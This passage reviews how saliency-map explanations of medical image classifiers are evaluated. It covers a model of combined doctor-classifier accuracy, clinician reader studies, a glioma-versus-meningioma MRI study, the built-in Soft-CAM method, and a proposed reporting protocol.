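Jin, Li and Hamarneh prove that if plausibility is independent of whether the prediction is correct, a person using the classifier can't be more accurate than both the person and the classifier alone. A simplified model shows why. Let $a_M$ be the classifier's accuracy and $a_D$ the doctor's. She accepts correct predictions with probability $t$ and wrong ones with probability $w$. Otherwise she relies on her own reading, which is equally accurate whether or not the classifier is right. The combined accuracy is

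$$a = a_M t + a_D\left[a_M(1-t) + (1-a_M)(1-w)\right]$$

If $t = w$, this is a weighted average of $a_M$ and $a_D$, which can't exceed the larger of the two. The numbers below are invented.

| Classifier alone | Doctor alone | Accepts correct predictions | Accepts wrong predictions | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 80% | 90% | 90% | 84.5% |
| 85% | 80% | 100% | 100% | 85.0% |
| 85% | 80% | 90% | 50% | 89.3% |
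| 95% | 70% | 90% | 50% | 93.9% |

A map that convinces the doctor every time raises her accuracy to the classifier's, but she could get the same result by copying its predictions. In the third row, she rejects half of the wrong predictions and does better than either she or the classifier would alone. In the last row, the same behaviour makes her less accurate than the classifier alone, because this classifier is much better and she overrules more correct predictions than wrong ones. To beat it while still accepting 90% of its correct predictions, she would have to reject more than 81% of the wrong ones.

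Doctors and classifiers probably also make mistakes on the same difficult scans, which would reduce the gain. The available signals look weak by this standard. At the training hospital in the chest X-ray study by Chapagai and colleagues, a map's concentration on the chest distinguished correct findings from wrong ones no better than chance.

### What reader studies found

A reader study measures the effect directly, by recording clinicians' decisions with and without explanations. Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical image classifiers. The median study had 10 clinicians, and the reviewers rated only eight studies as having a low risk of bias. These are some of the results on decisions:

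| Readers and setting | Explanation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 35 neurosurgeons reading 25 brain MRIs | SmoothGrad | 82.5% correct alone, 87.7% with the prediction, 88.5% with the map as well |
| 45 emergency physicians during clinical work | Grad-CAM | Physicians did not change their diagnoses |
| 28 clinicians diagnosing breast cancer | Increasingly detailed explanations | Diagnostic accuracy fell |
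| Clinicians in a study of example-based explanations | Examples instead of a heat map | Accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9% |

The neurosurgeons' final gain of 0.8 percentage points was not statistically significant. If each of them read every scan, it amounts to about seven more correct readings out of 875. They saw the three conditions in sequence, so part of any improvement could come from looking at the scan again. Yet Ud Din and colleagues count this study, for its rise from 82.5% to 88.5%, among the 23 of 34 that found a positive effect on decisions. Most of that rise came from the prediction, so the count overstates what explanations contributed.

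Clinicians often like explanations more than they benefit from them. Trust or confidence rose in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it explicitly, but only six studies explicitly tested safety, for instance by including wrong predictions. Two of the six found a benefit and two found harm. In one of the studies that found harm, clinicians followed 86% of the predictions that researchers had deliberately made wrong. Of the two that found a benefit, one used a design that made accepting a prediction less automatic, and the other presented contrasting explanations. Asking clinicians whether they understand a map isn't a substitute for testing safety, since a study of 27 ophthalmologists found that they often overestimated their understanding.

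Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested clinicians with models they had deliberately biased for certain patients, such as elderly or obese ones. *An Exploratory Study* reports that the clinicians' accuracy fell significantly and that showing them explanations did not offset the harm. Models that were not deliberately biased can also mislead clinicians. *Inequity in imaging*, a statement from a subcommittee of the European Society of Radiology, cites evidence that incorrect AI output has led radiologists to wrong decisions on mammograms, lung nodules and chest X-rays.

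To isolate the effect of a map, researchers should compare readers who see the prediction alone with readers who see the prediction and the map. They should include enough wrong predictions to report results for those cases separately. A map that helps readers when the prediction is correct and hurts them when it is wrong can look harmless on average, particularly if the study contains few wrong predictions.

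### A brain tumour study with several scores

Pagonis, Plomaritis and colleagues (2026), in *From Classification to Clinical Trust*, trained a three-dimensional ResNet-34 to distinguish gliomas from meningiomas on MRI. The network correctly classified 96% of 450 test patients. They made a saliency map from each of the network's four stages, using Grad-CAM for the first three. The last stage has only 4 × 4 × 4 cells, so for the fourth map they applied Grad-CAM to the average output of a decoder, a second network they trained to reconstruct the scan from the features of all four stages.

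The masking test replaced the 10% of voxels (three-dimensional pixels) that each map ranked highest. The score is the resulting drop in confidence minus the drop from random masking.

| Map | Drop beyond random masking | Hit rate | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 0.233 | 21.9% | 0.584 | 0.919 |
| Stage 2 | 0.291 | 6.4% | 0.616 | 0.851 |
| Stage 3 | 0.072 | 13.1% | 0.620 | 0.655 |
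| Stage 4, with decoder | 0.217 | 80.2% | 0.506 | 0.887 |

The stage 2 map has the largest drop but hits the tumour in only 6.4% of scans. The decoder's map has by far the best hit rate and also the best deletion score. The drops for stages 1, 2 and 4 don't differ significantly, so the masking test alone can't show which of these maps is best. Averaging also hides a difference between tumour types, since the stage 2 drop was 0.548 for gliomas and −0.010 for meningiomas.

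The decoder's map explains the prediction less directly than the other three maps, which depend on the score of the predicted label. The decoder's map depends on a reconstruction of the scan, so replacing the network's final classification layer with random weights would not change it. Its accuracy in finding tumours comes mostly from early features. When Pagonis and colleagues removed the decoder's input from stage 1, the hit rate fell from 80.2% to 8.6%. Those features come from a network trained to classify tumours, but the study did not test an untrained network, so it is unclear how much that training contributed.

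#### The scans outside the main test

The masking scores and hit rates in the table cover only the 420 test scans that the network classified correctly with a confidence above 0.9. Pagonis and colleagues restricted the scans to separate the quality of the maps from the uncertainty of the classifier. This is reasonable, but it excludes every wrong prediction, and a doctor deciding whether to trust the classifier needs to know about those.

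Their supplement reports the other 30 scans, 19 of which the network misclassified. The decoder's hit rate was almost the same, at 80.0%, but its score on the masking test fell from 0.217 to −0.068, meaning that masking the marked voxels lowered confidence less than random masking did. The map looked about as plausible on these scans, but the test no longer supported its faithfulness. The network's confidence was also little help in spotting the errors, since it was above 0.9 for 15 of the 19.

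Adding the 30 scans to the other 420 barely changes the averages, because the 30 make up only 7% of the total. The masking score becomes 0.198 and the hit rate stays at 80.2%. Thirty scans are too few for a firm conclusion, and the model was correct but less confident on 11 of them. The 19 errors need their own row in the table, preferably with results from further test sets.

#### The replacement value and the two datasets

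Pagonis and colleagues replaced masked voxels with the mean brightness of each MRI sequence to avoid unfamiliar intensities. In their normalized scans, however, the intensity of healthy tissue is about two standard deviations above zero, presumably because the black background lowers the mean. If they averaged over the whole volume, the replacement value was close to zero, much darker than healthy brain, and the masking may still have created conspicuous dark patches.

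The study also can't show whether the network used a shortcut. The gliomas and meningiomas came from separate datasets, and the average brightness of healthy tissue on FLAIR scans differed by 1.14 standard deviations between the two groups of test patients. If brightness follows a normal distribution in each group, this difference alone would be enough to tell which patient had which tumour in about 79% of randomly chosen glioma-meningioma pairs. Some of the difference may come from the tumours, which affect the normalization. Pagonis and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out that the predictions relied on information outside the tumour, and a high hit rate doesn't rule it out either.

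### Explanations built into the classifier

Soft-CAM avoids a separate saliency method by making the map part of the classifier. At each cell of the last feature grid, it adds up the filter responses $A^k_{ij}$ with learned weights $w^c_k$ to give the evidence for class $c$. The class score is the average over all $Z$ cells:

$$E^c_{ij} = \sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}, \qquad f_c(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} E^c_{ij}$$

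The map shows exactly how much each cell adds to the score. For a ResNet-50, this mostly reorders the computation, because the ordinary network gets the same result by averaging the filter responses before weighting them. The more important change is an optional training penalty on the map. Penalizing absolute values makes the map sparse by pushing weak evidence to zero, while penalizing squares keeps it more spread out.

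Exact contributions from cells don't guarantee a faithful map of the pixels. A cell may lie over a lesion but draw on a much larger part of the scan, so its evidence could come from a marker outside the lesion. MedicalPatchNet avoids this problem because it classifies each patch separately, but Soft-CAM needs a perturbation test on the scan itself. Jin, Li and Hamarneh likewise say that researchers must validate the faithfulness of built-in explanations.

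Berens divided the retinal images into patches and calculated what share of the 15 highest-ranked patches overlapped a marked lesion. The deletion test removed patches in the same order. These are the results with ResNet-50 networks:

| Map | Photographs: lesion overlap | Photographs: deletion | Cross-sections: lesion overlap | Cross-sections: deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.84 |
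| Guided Backpropagation | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.34 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.82 |
| Soft-CAM | 0.40 | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.84 |
| Sparse Soft-CAM | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.57 |

On the cross-sections, sparse Soft-CAM is best on both scores. On the photographs, it agrees best with the clinicians but does worse on deletion than all three conventional methods. Berens suggests that models may use signals that clinicians don't see. The weaker deletion result could also be partly because Soft-CAM explains a retrained network, which may react differently to missing patches. Like the main brain tumour test, the deletion test covered only correctly classified images.

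The sparse version of Soft-CAM was slightly less accurate than the ordinary network. It classified 89.5% of the retinal photographs correctly, compared with 89.9%, and 94.1% of the chest X-rays, compared with 95.3%. Soft-CAM is therefore a reasonable choice for a developer who is about to train a classifier, but only a reader study can show whether its maps improve diagnoses.

### A reporting protocol

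A regulation that requires only an explanation wouldn't ensure a faithful one. Jin, Li and Hamarneh cite Ircing and Švec, who name meeting regulatory standards as a motive for hiding a model's real decision process behind plausible reasons. A regulation would also have to specify the evidence required. Medical imaging has had a reporting checklist, CLAIM, since 2020, and *Inequity in imaging* presents it as a way to improve AI research and its reporting. Researchers could report the items below alongside such a checklist. The table applies them to the decoder's map from the brain tumour study.

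| Item | What the study reports | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The marked voxels influence the network's confidence | The intended use of the map |
| Intervention and replacement value | The top 10% of voxels, replaced by the mean of each sequence | A second value, such as realistic healthy tissue |
| Faithfulness and control | A drop 0.217 larger than with random masking | The same test on a map from an untrained network |
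| Mask agreement and control | A hit rate of 80.2%, against 1.8% for a random voxel | An average mask, an edge detector and an untrained network |
| Wrong predictions | 30 scans that mix errors with less confident correct predictions | The 19 errors alone, with confidence intervals |
| Disagreements | Separate scores for each stage and tumour type | An explanation of which score matters for the intended use |
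| Effect on decisions | A small review by clinicians who knew the true diagnoses | Decisions with the prediction alone and with the map added |

The claim determines which rows are essential. A developer who claims only that the map locates tumours can omit the faithfulness test but has to compare the map with a segmentation network. A claim that the map helps doctors recognize wrong predictions depends on the last row, whatever the other scores are.

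Researchers should avoid combining the scores into one number, because it can hide large differences between maps. Among the four brain tumour maps, the stage 1 map and the decoder's map have the same average rank across the four measures, 1.75, but the brightest point lies inside the tumour in 22% of scans for one and 80% for the other.
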